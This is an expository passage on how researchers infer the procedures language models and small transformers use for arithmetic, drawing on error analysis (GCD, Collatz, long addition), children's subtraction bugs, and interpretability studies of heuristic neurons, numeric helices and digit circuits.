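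Chan and Cotterell prove an upper limit on the number of questions needed if, for each question, the programs predicting any one answer hold at most half the weight. Each answer then eliminates at least half the weight. For the 1,482 four-operand expressions from earlier, weighted equally, the limit is ten questions. Arithmetic usually needs fewer, because a numerical answer can separate dozens of candidates at once.

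They tested the method on 1,114 functions, using up to 30 examples for each, and compared it with letting the language model choose its own questions and decide when to stop. With ten initial examples, accuracy rose from 11% to 33% for Olmo 3 7B and from 30% to 42% for Qwen2.5 32B, but fell from 26% to 23% for Ministral 8B. Picking the most informative question mainly reduced the number of questions needed, since other ways of choosing questions led to similar accuracy.

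The method often stops too early because language models are overconfident about their first guesses. A wrong program may start with most of the weight and be accepted before any question has ruled it out. The method also assumes that every output is correct. If the black box is a language model, one wrong answer would eliminate the true rule, so lowering a candidate's weight after a mismatch would be safer than discarding the candidate.

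### What a wider class costs

Adding operations to SoLiS lets it recover some of the arithmetic rules it misses, but not all of them. For instance, adding a maximum operation wouldn't recover the length of a player's longest touchdown run unless the procedure for finding operands also changed.

Each new operation also brings new rivals. This table shows how often some of them agree with x1 − x2 on the 190 pairs of anchor numbers up to 20 that keep the larger number first:

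| Added operation | Rival to x1 − x2 | Pairs on which they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max(x1, x2) − x2 | 190 |
| Sine | x1 − x2 + sin(πx1) | 190 |
| Remainder | remainder of x1 divided by x2 | 90 |
| Rounding down | x1/x2, rounded down | 19 |

The remainder is the most troublesome, because its tree is as short as the one for x1 − x2. The two functions give the same answer whenever x1 is less than twice x2, as with 10 and 7 or the census numbers. If the model follows x1 − x2, the remainder will also fit six random groups about 1% of the time. Among the eight functions considered earlier, the chance of such a match was at most one in a million.

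Well-chosen anchors can distinguish x1 − x2 from all four alternatives. For 12 and 5, the difference is 7, while the remainder and the rounded quotient are both 2. Ruling out the maximum requires a pair with the smaller number first, and ruling out the sine requires a non-integer such as 10.5. It therefore makes sense to add operations one at a time and choose new anchors for each.

Comparing results from different subsets of the groups is as useful here as it was for the matrix solver. Vafa and colleagues' control suggests also replacing the model with software that follows a known rule and makes mistakes at about the model's rate. If the search can't recover the known rule from the software's answers, its failure to find a rule in the model's answers is only weak evidence that the model has none.

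## What do a model's wrong answers reveal about its rule?

Wrong answers, which the solver has so far only had to tolerate or outvote, can also show which procedure produced them. Faulty methods usually go wrong in different ways, whereas all correct methods give the same answers, so correct answers can't show which method the model used.

Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, used this idea to work out what schoolchildren were doing wrong in arithmetic. One fault they describe is subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top, and so never borrowing. For 10,477 − 7,459, this gives 9 − 7 = 2 in the units, 7 − 5 = 2 in the tens, 4 − 4 = 0 in the hundreds and 7 − 0 = 7 in the thousands. The leading 1 stays, so the answer is 17,022.

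Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, list dozens of such faults. Here are three of them applied to the census numbers, with two correct methods for comparison:

| Procedure | Answer to 10,477 − 7,459 |
|---|---|
| Column subtraction | 3,018 |
| Counting up from 7,459 | 3,018 |
| Smaller digit from larger in each column | 17,022 |
| Borrowing ten without reducing the next column | 13,028 |
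| Writing 0 wherever a borrow is needed | 10,020 |

### Diagnosing children's subtraction

Brown and colleagues describe a boy who, whenever a column added up to ten or more, wrote down the carried 1 and forgot the units digit. For much of a school year, his teacher thought his answers were random. One word problem called for 2,975 + 1,828, and he answered 3,191, writing 1 for 5 + 8, 9 for 7 + 2, 1 for 9 + 8 and 3 for 2 + 1. He had chosen the right operation, but the teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

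To diagnose such faults automatically, Brown and colleagues divided each skill into subprocedures, such as borrowing or finding the difference in a column, and wrote two or three faulty versions of each. Their program swaps in the faulty versions, alone or in combination, and looks for a set that reproduces the pupil's answers. This resembles the SoLiS search, except that the candidates are procedures that act on digits instead of expressions in x1 and x2. The difference matters for a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, because this pupil gets 10 − 7 = 17, 12 − 5 = 13 and 15 − 4 = 11, and none of the eight two-operand functions considered earlier fits all three answers.

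The choice of questions matters as much here as it did for expressions. The third answer, 11, is correct because 15 − 4 needs no borrowing. Of the 190 pairs of anchor numbers that put the larger number first, only 63 need borrowing, so the other 127 can't reveal this fault.

Similar questions can also support a wrong diagnosis. In a game that Brown and colleagues built for training teachers, the computer played a pupil who answered 13 to 17 + 5. One team tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, and decided that the pupil was adding the carry back into the column it came from. For 17 + 5, this turns the 12 in the units column into 1 + 2 = 3, which gives 13. On 21 + 39 their theory predicts 51, but the computer answered 15. All the answers fit a pupil who adds up all the digits, since 1 + 7 + 5 is 13 and 2 + 1 + 3 + 9 is 15. By coincidence, the two theories agree on all three earlier sums.

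Brown and VanLehn therefore attribute a particular fault to a pupil only if it generates the pupil's answers to an entire test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. They call other errors slips, in which the pupil did something unintended. They also tried to explain why some faults occur and others don't. In their theory, a pupil who reaches an impossible step improvises. A pupil who hasn't learned to borrow and meets 7 − 9 might swap the digits, write 0 or give up, and each of these repairs produces a fault from the catalogue. The theory generated 21 known faults, ten that nobody had yet observed and one that Brown and VanLehn considered absurd. Such a theory gives some protection against inventing a procedure just to fit the available answers.

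Even so, programs of this type couldn't diagnose about half of the children they analysed, according to *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992; this is a different Burton). One difficulty is that children's faults change. VanLehn's *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* describes "bug migration", in which one fault soon replaces another. A language model with fixed weights is easier to diagnose in these respects, because it doesn't learn between separate questions and can answer thousands of them.

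### A network whose errors follow a rule

In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) found a network whose wrong answers were almost as predictable as its right ones. He trained small transformers, most with four layers, to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. For example, the GCD of 8 and 12 is 4. The networks learned only from examples, with numbers up to a million written as strings of digits.

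With ordinary base-10 digits, the best network answered 84.7% of random pairs correctly, but whether it was right depended on the GCD. When Charton tested about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100, the network got only 13 of the 100 values right: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. About 84% of random pairs have one of these GCDs (61% have a GCD of 1), which explains the high score.

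Three rules describe its answers:

1. The network gives the same answer to almost all pairs (99.9%) that have the same GCD.
2. The GCDs it gets right are products of primes that divide the base. In base 10, they are the products of one number from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and one from 1, 5 and 25.
3. For any GCD, it answers with the largest number on this list that divides the GCD.

The GCD of 300,210 and 600,030 is 30. The numbers on the list that divide 30 are 1, 2, 5 and 10, so the rules predict 10. In Charton's test, the network answered 10 for 100% of pairs with a GCD of 30, after rounding.

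Charton's explanation is that the network uses only the last digits. Both numbers end in 0, so both are divisible by 10, and their endings, 10 and 30, show that neither is divisible by 4 or 25. Divisibility by 3 depends on all of a number's digits, and the network hasn't learned to test for it.

Changing the base tests this explanation, because it changes which divisors are visible in the last digits. Charton trained networks in other bases, and their errors changed as expected:

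| True GCD | Answer in base 10 | Answer in base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 30 | 10 | 2 |
| 32 | 16 | 32 |

Occasional slips in a standard method for computing GCDs would not explain why a network answers 5 in one base and 1 in the other. Charton writes that the networks learn only the divisors they can check from the last two digits, but in base 10, checking divisibility by 8 takes three digits and checking divisibility by 16 takes four. The rules that describe the outputs are therefore better established than the explanation of how the network produces them.

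The rules also depend on training. In base 1000, one network got the same 13 GCDs right, then made no apparent progress for about 100 rounds of training. Within five more rounds, its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%. It soon learned multiples of 3 as well, bringing the total to 22. The third rule still held, with a longer list of correct GCDs. But when Charton trained networks on equal numbers of pairs for every GCD, the rules no longer fully described the answers.

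Anchor numbers would have been a poor way to find these rules, because about 90% of the numbers in the original training data were above 100,000. The network was almost never trained on a pair like 6 and 9, so its answers to such pairs might not have followed the same pattern.

### The right calculation with the wrong number of steps

A GCD network only has to sort pairs into a fairly small number of classes. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, studied what they call a long Collatz step, a calculation with millions of possible answers. It starts with an odd number n. The first loop replaces n with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and the second halves that result until it is odd again. Starting from 7, the first loop gives 11, 17 and 26, and one halving gives 13. Starting from 53, the first loop gives 80, and four halvings give 40, 20, 10 and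 5.

They trained 56 small transformers, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples each, with starting numbers up to a trillion. The best networks, in bases such as 24 and 32, got 99.7% of new examples right. The base-11 network got 37% right and the base-3 network 25%.

Many of the wrong answers were even, although the correct answer is always odd. The base-27 network gave an even number for 25% of the test examples, and these made up 88% of its errors. If it had been guessing, only about half of its errors would have been even. Charton and Narayanan then divided each wrong answer by the correct one. In about 70% of the failures of networks with odd bases, the result was exactly a small power of 2, such as 2, 4 or 8. This is what happens if a network stops halving too early. For example, a network that starts from 53 and halves only three times answers 10, which is twice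 the correct answer.

A ratio of 2 could have other causes, but these errors occurred on the inputs where a limit on halvings would produce them. When the first loop had one step, the base-27 network could handle up to three halvings. When more were needed, it nearly always answered as if there were three. It had similar limits for longer first loops, and 99% of its answers on inputs that exceeded these limits were wrong by a power of 2.

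The loop lengths also explain each network's accuracy. Charton and Narayanan prove that the last binary digits of the starting number determine both lengths. A quarter of odd numbers need only one step in each loop, which matches the base-3 network's 25% accuracy. Another eighth need two steps in the first loop and one in the second, which brings the total to 37.5%, close to the base-11 network's score. When they sorted inputs by binary ending into narrow enough classes, each network got either more than 95% or less than 1% of each class right.

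Most of the remaining errors came from stopping the first loop too early. Each missing step multiplies the answer by about 2/3. For example, starting from 7, taking two steps instead of three gives 17, and halving that gives 8.5, which is 0.65 times the correct answer of 13. For large numbers, the ratio is almost exactly 2/3. The base-26 network could handle at most six steps in the first loop. When a number needed more, the network usually answered as if there were six steps and one halving, sometimes dropping the last digit.

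Charton and Narayanan conclude that in more than 90% of failures, the network did the right calculation with the wrong loop lengths. The most accurate networks, base-24 and base-32, are an exception. They made only 243 and 265 errors on 100,000 examples, and most of their wrong answers were within 1% of the correct one, with the right digits at the beginning and end. These errors look more like mistakes within a calculation that used the right loop lengths.

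The errors don't show how a network finds the loop lengths, which is especially puzzling in odd bases, where the last few digits don't reveal the binary ending. To test whether the networks first convert the number to binary, Charton and Narayanan trained other networks on only that kind of conversion. None of those that started from an odd base got even 0.2% right, so Charton and Narayanan rejected the idea. But odd-base networks trained to output only the two loop lengths also failed, always answering 1 and 1, although similar networks clearly used other lengths in the full task. Failure to learn a step in isolation is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't perform that step within a larger task.

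### Errors in long addition

Commercial language models learn from text of every kind, so we have less reason to expect a single rule behind their errors. But Bie and colleagues found that two types of mistake explain most of the errors leading 2025 models made in long addition. They gave each model 10,000 sums, 100 for each length from 1 to 100 digits.

In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 = 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits match a sum misaligned by up to ten places in either direction.

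A close-carry error is carrying from a column that adds up to 9, or failing to carry from one that adds up to 10, counting any carry into it. For example, the two census numbers give 10,477 + 7,459 = 17,936. The hundreds column is 4 + 4 plus a carried 1, which makes 9, so nothing carries into the thousands. A model that carries anyway answers 18,936. Only the first wrong digit from the left counts towards this classification.

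Here are the shares of errors that fit either type, with each developer's models together:

| Model | Share of errors explained |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's were misalignments. More than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither type.

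With 20 possible shifts, some wrong answers could match a shifted sum by accident. Bie and colleagues estimate that a random answer has about a 20 in a million chance of matching, or 0.002%, because there are roughly a million possible sets of six leading digits. Real wrong answers aren't random, but accidental matches would have to be thousands of times more common than this estimate to explain the results.

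They give no such estimate for close carries, but a rough one is possible. About 20% of columns add up to 9 or 10. If a model replaced one digit at random, the error would match a close carry by chance only if it were next to such a column and were the one wrong digit out of nine that fits, which happens about 2% of the time. If the wrong digits were always off by exactly 1, about 10% would match. Coincidence is therefore a greater concern for close carries than for misalignments, but it still can't explain most of Claude's errors.

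The misalignments also show a pattern that doesn't follow from their definition. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because its tokenizer then leaves no short token at the end. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also seem to group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which seem to treat each digit as a token, usually shifted it by one. This suggests that models misalign numbers by whole tokens. But short tokens can't be the only cause, since the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall.

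### Slips or a faulty rule?

Close-carry errors could come from a faulty rule, such as "always carry when a column adds up to 9", or from occasional slips. Bie and colleagues tested a simple model of slips, in which a language model makes a mistake at each close carry with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability of getting a sum with n close carries right is then (1 − p)^n, which is about 74% when p is 2% and n is 15.

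To test this, they selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and chose p for each language model to match its overall error rate. They then compared how many close carries each model got right before its first mistake with how many it would get right if its mistakes were independent. The results were often similar, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models made fewer mistakes than expected at the last close carry, near the right-hand end of the number.

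A pupil who always carried at 9 would fail at the first opportunity every time, so this pattern is evidence of slips rather than a wrong rule. The GCD network's wrong answers, by contrast, follow from its rule, so asking it again wouldn't correct them. Slips are also plausible because Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, could read the correct sum from a smaller model's internal values even when its answer was wrong.

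The error rate can also suggest that a model uses more than one procedure. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests a formula for how accuracy changes with problem length. The formula assumes that a model uses the same method at every length. On ordinary addition, it fitted a Gemini Flash model and a DeepSeek model but did not fit a Gemini Pro model at all. It fitted all three when the prompt made them split the numbers into lists of digits and follow fixed steps. One explanation is that Gemini Pro normally switches between methods as the numbers get longer. If so, its errors on 80-digit sums may reveal little about how it adds 20-digit numbers.

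### When different procedures make the same error

The error categories "misalignment" and "close carry" take their names from column addition as taught in school. Bie and colleagues chose these categories because they are natural for people. Another procedure can produce the same wrong answers, so these errors do not show that a model adds in columns.

Suppose a network estimates a sum and works out its last three digits separately. For 10,477 + 7,459, the estimate might be a little high, at 18,010 instead of 17,936, so the network takes 18 as the number of thousands. It then appends the correct last three digits, 936, and answers 18,936. This is the close-carry error described above, even though the network never added a column or carried a 1.

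Well-chosen sums could settle the matter, though more errors of the same type wouldn't. In both 10,477 + 7,424 = 17,901 and 10,477 + 7,522 = 17,999, the hundreds column adds up to 9. A model that slips at close carries with a fixed probability should wrongly give an answer in the 18,000s equally often for both sums. A model that relies on an estimate should make that error much more often on the second sum, because 17,999 is close to 18,000. The approach is the same as choosing anchor numbers on which two expressions differ, except that the predictions are about how often each error occurs.

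This kind of evidence disappears when a model stops making mistakes. Newer models no longer make many of these errors, at least when they can write out their reasoning, as Mohsenvand's test showed for sums of fewer than 300 digits. Longer sums might still reveal a pattern, but they also test whether a model can copy hundreds of digits accurately, which has little to do with how it adds 10 and 7.

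The two ways of studying a model's rule therefore need different numbers. Models rarely get anchor numbers wrong, so the groups SoLiS collects contain almost no information about procedure. One could use small numbers to find the expression and then increase their size until errors appear. The first errors are probably the most useful, because the model is less likely to change its method over a small increase in length than over a large one.

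## What does looking inside a model show about its arithmetic?

Researchers who have a model's weights can record the values it computes on the way to an answer, change some of them and see what happens. This lets them study its arithmetic even when it makes no mistakes. Most of this work uses numbers of one to three digits, the range that anchor numbers come from.

### The parts and the tools

For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the token's running state. The network is a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B), and each layer adds to the running state instead of replacing it. Within a layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron combines values from the running state into a single number, its activation,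 and adds a fixed pattern to the state in proportion to that activation.

After the last layer, the network converts the final token's state into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. In "226 − 68 =", the final token is the equals sign. Attention therefore has to bring information about both numbers and the minus sign to that position, and the final state there has to give 158 the highest logit.

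These are the main tools for finding out how that happens:

| Tool | What the researcher does | What a clear result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Trains a simple formula to read a quantity, such as the answer, from the running state | The state contains the information |
| Early decoding | Applies the network's final conversion step at an earlier layer | Which token the state favours at that layer |
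| Activation patching | Replaces an internal value with its value from another question | The value influences the answer |
| Ablation | Sets part of the network to zero or to its average value | The network needs that part for these questions |
| Attribution graph | Builds a more readable substitute for the network and traces what contributed to one answer | A hypothesis to test on the original network |

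A probe can find information that has no effect on the answer. For example, Sun and colleagues read correct sums from a model that answered wrongly. Patching and ablation give better evidence of a cause because researchers change the network and measure the effect. Ablation can still understate a part's importance if other parts do the same job.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether models calculate with a general procedure or recall memorized answers. They studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on bare calculations in which each operand and each answer was a single token.

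To find the parts that matter for 226 − 68, they also ran the model on an unrelated question, such as 21 + 17. They then copied the output of one attention head or one MLP at a time from that run into the run for 226 − 68. A part mattered if the copy made 38 more likely or 158 less likely. Only a few attention heads mattered, and each copied an operand or the operator to the final position. Most of the effect came from MLPs, especially those in the middle and late layers at the equals sign. Consistent with this, probes could read the answer accurately only from the final position and only from layer 16 onwards.

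The circuit consists of the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. To measure its faithfulness, Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average values and compared the correct answer's logit with the highest logit. They scaled the result so that the full model scores 1 and a model with every part averaged scores 0. The circuit scored 0.96. A circuit that slightly preferred 157 to the correct answer, 158, would get the question wrong but lose very little on this measure, so a score of 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit answered 96% of questions correctly.

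Within the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Many of them respond to a simple pattern. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. It can do this from the rough sizes of the two operands, without the exact result. Other neurons respond to an even first operand, a certain remainder or two equal operands. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern, called a heuristic.

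No single heuristic gives the answer, but their effects add up. In this simplified example, each of four heuristics adds one point to every number that fits it. Only the first comes from Nikankin and colleagues' example:

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | 130 to 160 | Even | Remainder 3 after division by 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
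| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each heuristic fits many numbers, but only 158 fits all four. In the real network, many more neurons contribute, and by different amounts.

Two ablation experiments tested this account. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on questions that fit the heuristic fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other questions fell less. The remaining heuristics still supported the right answer, so accuracy didn't collapse. In the other experiment, they worked out which heuristics should apply to a particular question and removed the neurons that matched them best. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

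Matching neurons explain the model's mistakes less well. In a comparison of 50 questions the model got right and 50 it got wrong, the questions it got wrong had more matching neurons, not fewer. Those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

The network has memorised many separate facts, as in a stored table, but each fact covers a large set of questions rather than just one. The network can therefore answer a question it has never seen. It does not use column subtraction.

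### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how the running state represents a number. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked at how the state changed from one number to the next. Parts of it repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Another part changed roughly in a straight line between 0 and 99. A point that circles while moving steadily forward traces a helix, like a coiled spring, and their formula combines one line with four circles:

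helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The brackets hold nine values, one for the line and two for each circle. C is a matrix of fitted coefficients that turns these nine values into a full running state.

Each circle works like a clock with T hours. On the 10-hour clock, 36 is at 6 o'clock and 59 is at 9 o'clock. Moving 9 hours on from 6 o'clock passes the top and ends at 5, the last digit of 95. On the 100-hour clock, the same addition ends at 95. An exact reading of that clock would give the whole answer, but neighbouring numbers are very close together on it, and the smaller clocks separate them.

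A network could carry out the rotation with a standard identity:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

On the 10-hour clock, 36 is at an angle of 216° and 59 is at 324°. The right-hand side is −0.65 − 0.35 = −1, which is the cosine of 180°, and 180° on this clock is 5.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a question with the wrong first number. They then replaced that number's running state with the state that the helix formula gives for the right number. The table shows how much this raised the correct answer's logit at the best layer. For comparison, it includes the result of copying the real state and of copying a nine-value summary that assumes no particular shape:

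| Task | Real state | Helix | Nine-value summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a/5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |

The helix preserves most of what the model needs for addition and subtraction. The shapeless summary works better for multiplication and division, so the helix must leave out something useful in the state. A control helix, fitted to the numbers in shuffled order, did not preserve what the model needs.

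In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for a and b to the final token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert it into logits. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, so the model's use of the trigonometric identity remains a hypothesis. They note that small networks trained on similar tasks can combine circles differently.

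The helix also matters less in some models than in others. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, looked for the directions in the running state that control a model's answer, and kept only the 11 that best matched such circles. These accounted for 84% of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% in the newer Gemma 4 12B.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connect the circles to individual neurons. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that fall into separate clusters, each of which adds modulo a single number. The model uses these neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about hours, weekdays and months.

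To answer "what month is six months after August?", Llama 3.1 8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 into February, rather than counting around a 12-month cycle. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from this question into an ordinary addition, the model tended to answer 14 (or, oddly, 114). Even on month questions that the model got wrong, the copied state gave the correct sum in 63% of cases, so many of the mistakes happened in the conversion. Someone who saw only the correct answers would recover the rule "add, then take the remainder after division by 12". That rule is right, but the model does surprisingly badly when asked to calculate such remainders directly.

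### Separate circuits for separate digits

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found that different groups of neurons control different digits of an answer, even in models that write all three digits as one token. They gave each model 1,000 three-digit additions without carries and looked for neurons whose activations depended on the digits in one column. For example, a neuron belongs to the units group if it responds similarly to 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, which both have 7 + 1 in the units column.

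They then moved one group's activations from one sum to another. With the units group from 261 + 512 = 773, a model working on 347 + 231 should answer 573 instead of 578. The table shows how often a swap changed the intended digit and left the other two alone:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

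These rates are high given that a swap has to produce one particular wrong answer, but most swaps failed in the largest model. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer belonged to one of the groups, so the groups narrow down the location of the calculation much less than the heuristic neurons do.

Carries seem to come from outside the units group. Baeumel and colleagues took the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and put it into 347 + 231 = 578. Swaps like this mainly favoured answers like 572, which has the new units digit but no carry, over answers like 582, which has both.

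Models that write one digit per token organize the calculation differently. When Gemma 2 9B, one such model, is about to write the first digit of a three-digit sum, most of its late MLP neurons respond to the hundreds column. A smaller group responds to the tens column for a few layers, possibly to check for a carry, and no late MLP neurons respond to the units column.

Gemma 4 12B also encodes information about the next digit before it writes the current one. Juan and colleagues studied two-digit answers and separated the activation directions that affect the digit the model is about to write from those that don't. Swapping the components along the directions that don't affect it between two answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, left the 5 in place but changed the next digit as predicted in 77.6% of cases.

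### Two paths to 36 + 59

According to an earlier explanation of close-carry errors, a network estimates a sum and separately works out its last digits. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found something very similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models.

They used attribution graphs. Their substitute network replaces the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features, which are easier to interpret because each tends to respond to one recognisable pattern. For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths:

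- One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" leads to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- The other path finds the last digit. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

Of the nearby numbers ending in 5 (85, 95 and 105), 95 is the closest to 92. The estimate can be off by a few units without changing the answer, and no step has to carry a 1, although Claude, when asked how it got 95, described carrying the 1 as taught in school. But an estimate of 89 would be closer to 85 than to 95, and the answer would be ten too low.

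The 6-and-9 feature is also active in text that isn't obviously arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the publication year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, this is good evidence that the feature helps determine the last digit. The experiment doesn't test the path that estimates the size.

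Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among those successes. But the features are probably not artifacts of the substitute network, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the last digit of a sum, its tens digit, or whether it is odd or even.

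### Symbols, words and code

Most of these experiments use bare calculations, whereas the method of recovering a rule from anchor numbers starts from a question in words. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, July 2026) compared the neurons that three Llama 3 models use for the same calculation in symbols, in Python code and in a short word problem. The format affected accuracy, with Llama 3 8B getting 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words.

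The most important neurons for the three formats overlapped, especially among the top 50 to 100 in each layer. Keeping only the shared neurons in the late MLPs preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, while removing them badly reduced it.

Naganna and colleagues also took calculations that the model got wrong in symbols but right in words or code, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from different activity within it. A simpler explanation is that these neurons help write the answer, so copying their activations from a successful run also copies the right answer.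 The experiment therefore shows that the neurons can produce the answer in either format, but not what went wrong in the failed run.

It's also unclear whether a shared neuron has the same function in every format. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B matched the same heuristics in all three formats, although the partial overlap was much greater than chance.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared whole circuits in five open models. The circuit for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" resembled the one for "two times one plus three", but not the one for merely spelling out the same expression, so the task mattered more than the notation. The circuit for longer school word problems fell in between, which would make sense if a model has to understand the story before it can calculate. This last evidence is weak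 because the models solved only 11% to 37% of the word problems. Kisako and colleagues also warn that two circuits with little overlap may still share a few important connections.

In Gemma 4 12B, the directions that control an answer differ between text and images, but they are arranged in the same way. Juan and colleagues found the directions for sums and differences written as text and tested them on the same calculations shown as images, and vice versa. On average, directions from the other format had about half the effect of the format's own directions. After they were rotated and rescaled, they had 91% of that effect.

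### Strong and weak calculators

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, used early decoding to compare GPT-NeoX-20B, which is good at short sums, with GPT-2 XL, which can't do them. In GPT-NeoX-20B, but not in GPT-2 XL, attention and MLPs have clearly different roles. After some attention steps in the middle layers, the top decoded token is one of the operands, which never happens after an MLP step. The MLPs combine the information, and the correct sum becomes a leading candidate only around layers 35 to 40 of 44, though for sums below 100 it can appear as early as layer 26.

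The stronger model got at most 12% of calculations with three operands, such as 75 + 16 − 48, right. In 62% of these cases, early decoding showed no more than one operand reaching the final position, so the model may have lacked the numbers it needed. But early decoding can miss information that the state holds in another form. It often showed only one operand even for two-operand sums that the model got right.

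This comparison can't establish that the division of labour causes better arithmetic, because the two models also differ greatly in size and training data. The point at which an answer appears also depends partly on the method used to detect it. Probes found the answer halfway through Llama 3 8B, while early decoding found it near the end of GPT-NeoX-20B. Differences between the models may explain part of that gap, but a probe is also trained to extract the answer from states that the network's final step can't yet decode.

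### How the accounts fit together

The four main accounts have a similar structure. In each, the network handles the size of the answer and its last digit at least partly separately:

| Account | Size of the answer | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | Neurons for ranges such as 150 to 180 | Neurons for remainders |
| Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | The line and the 100-hour clock | The 2-, 5- and 10-hour clocks |
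| Digit circuits (Baeumel and colleagues) | Hundreds and tens groups | Units group |
| Two paths (Lindsey and colleagues) | Features for approximate sums | Features for pairs of last digits |

The accounts therefore differ partly in how they describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even results is a heuristic in the first account, reads the 2-hour clock in the second, and belongs to the units group in the third. Baeumel and colleagues found such a neuron in the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. They suggest that heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits, though they examined only a small selection of neurons.

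Other differences are harder to reconcile. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models have no general algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark name one. They disagree about how neurons turn two numbers into their sum, a step that neither study isolated. "Algorithm" is a fair description if a few neurons perform the same rotation for every pair, but "bag of heuristics" is better if many neurons each handle a limited set of cases, even if the result lies on a helix. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that support the first description, at least for small sums in one model.

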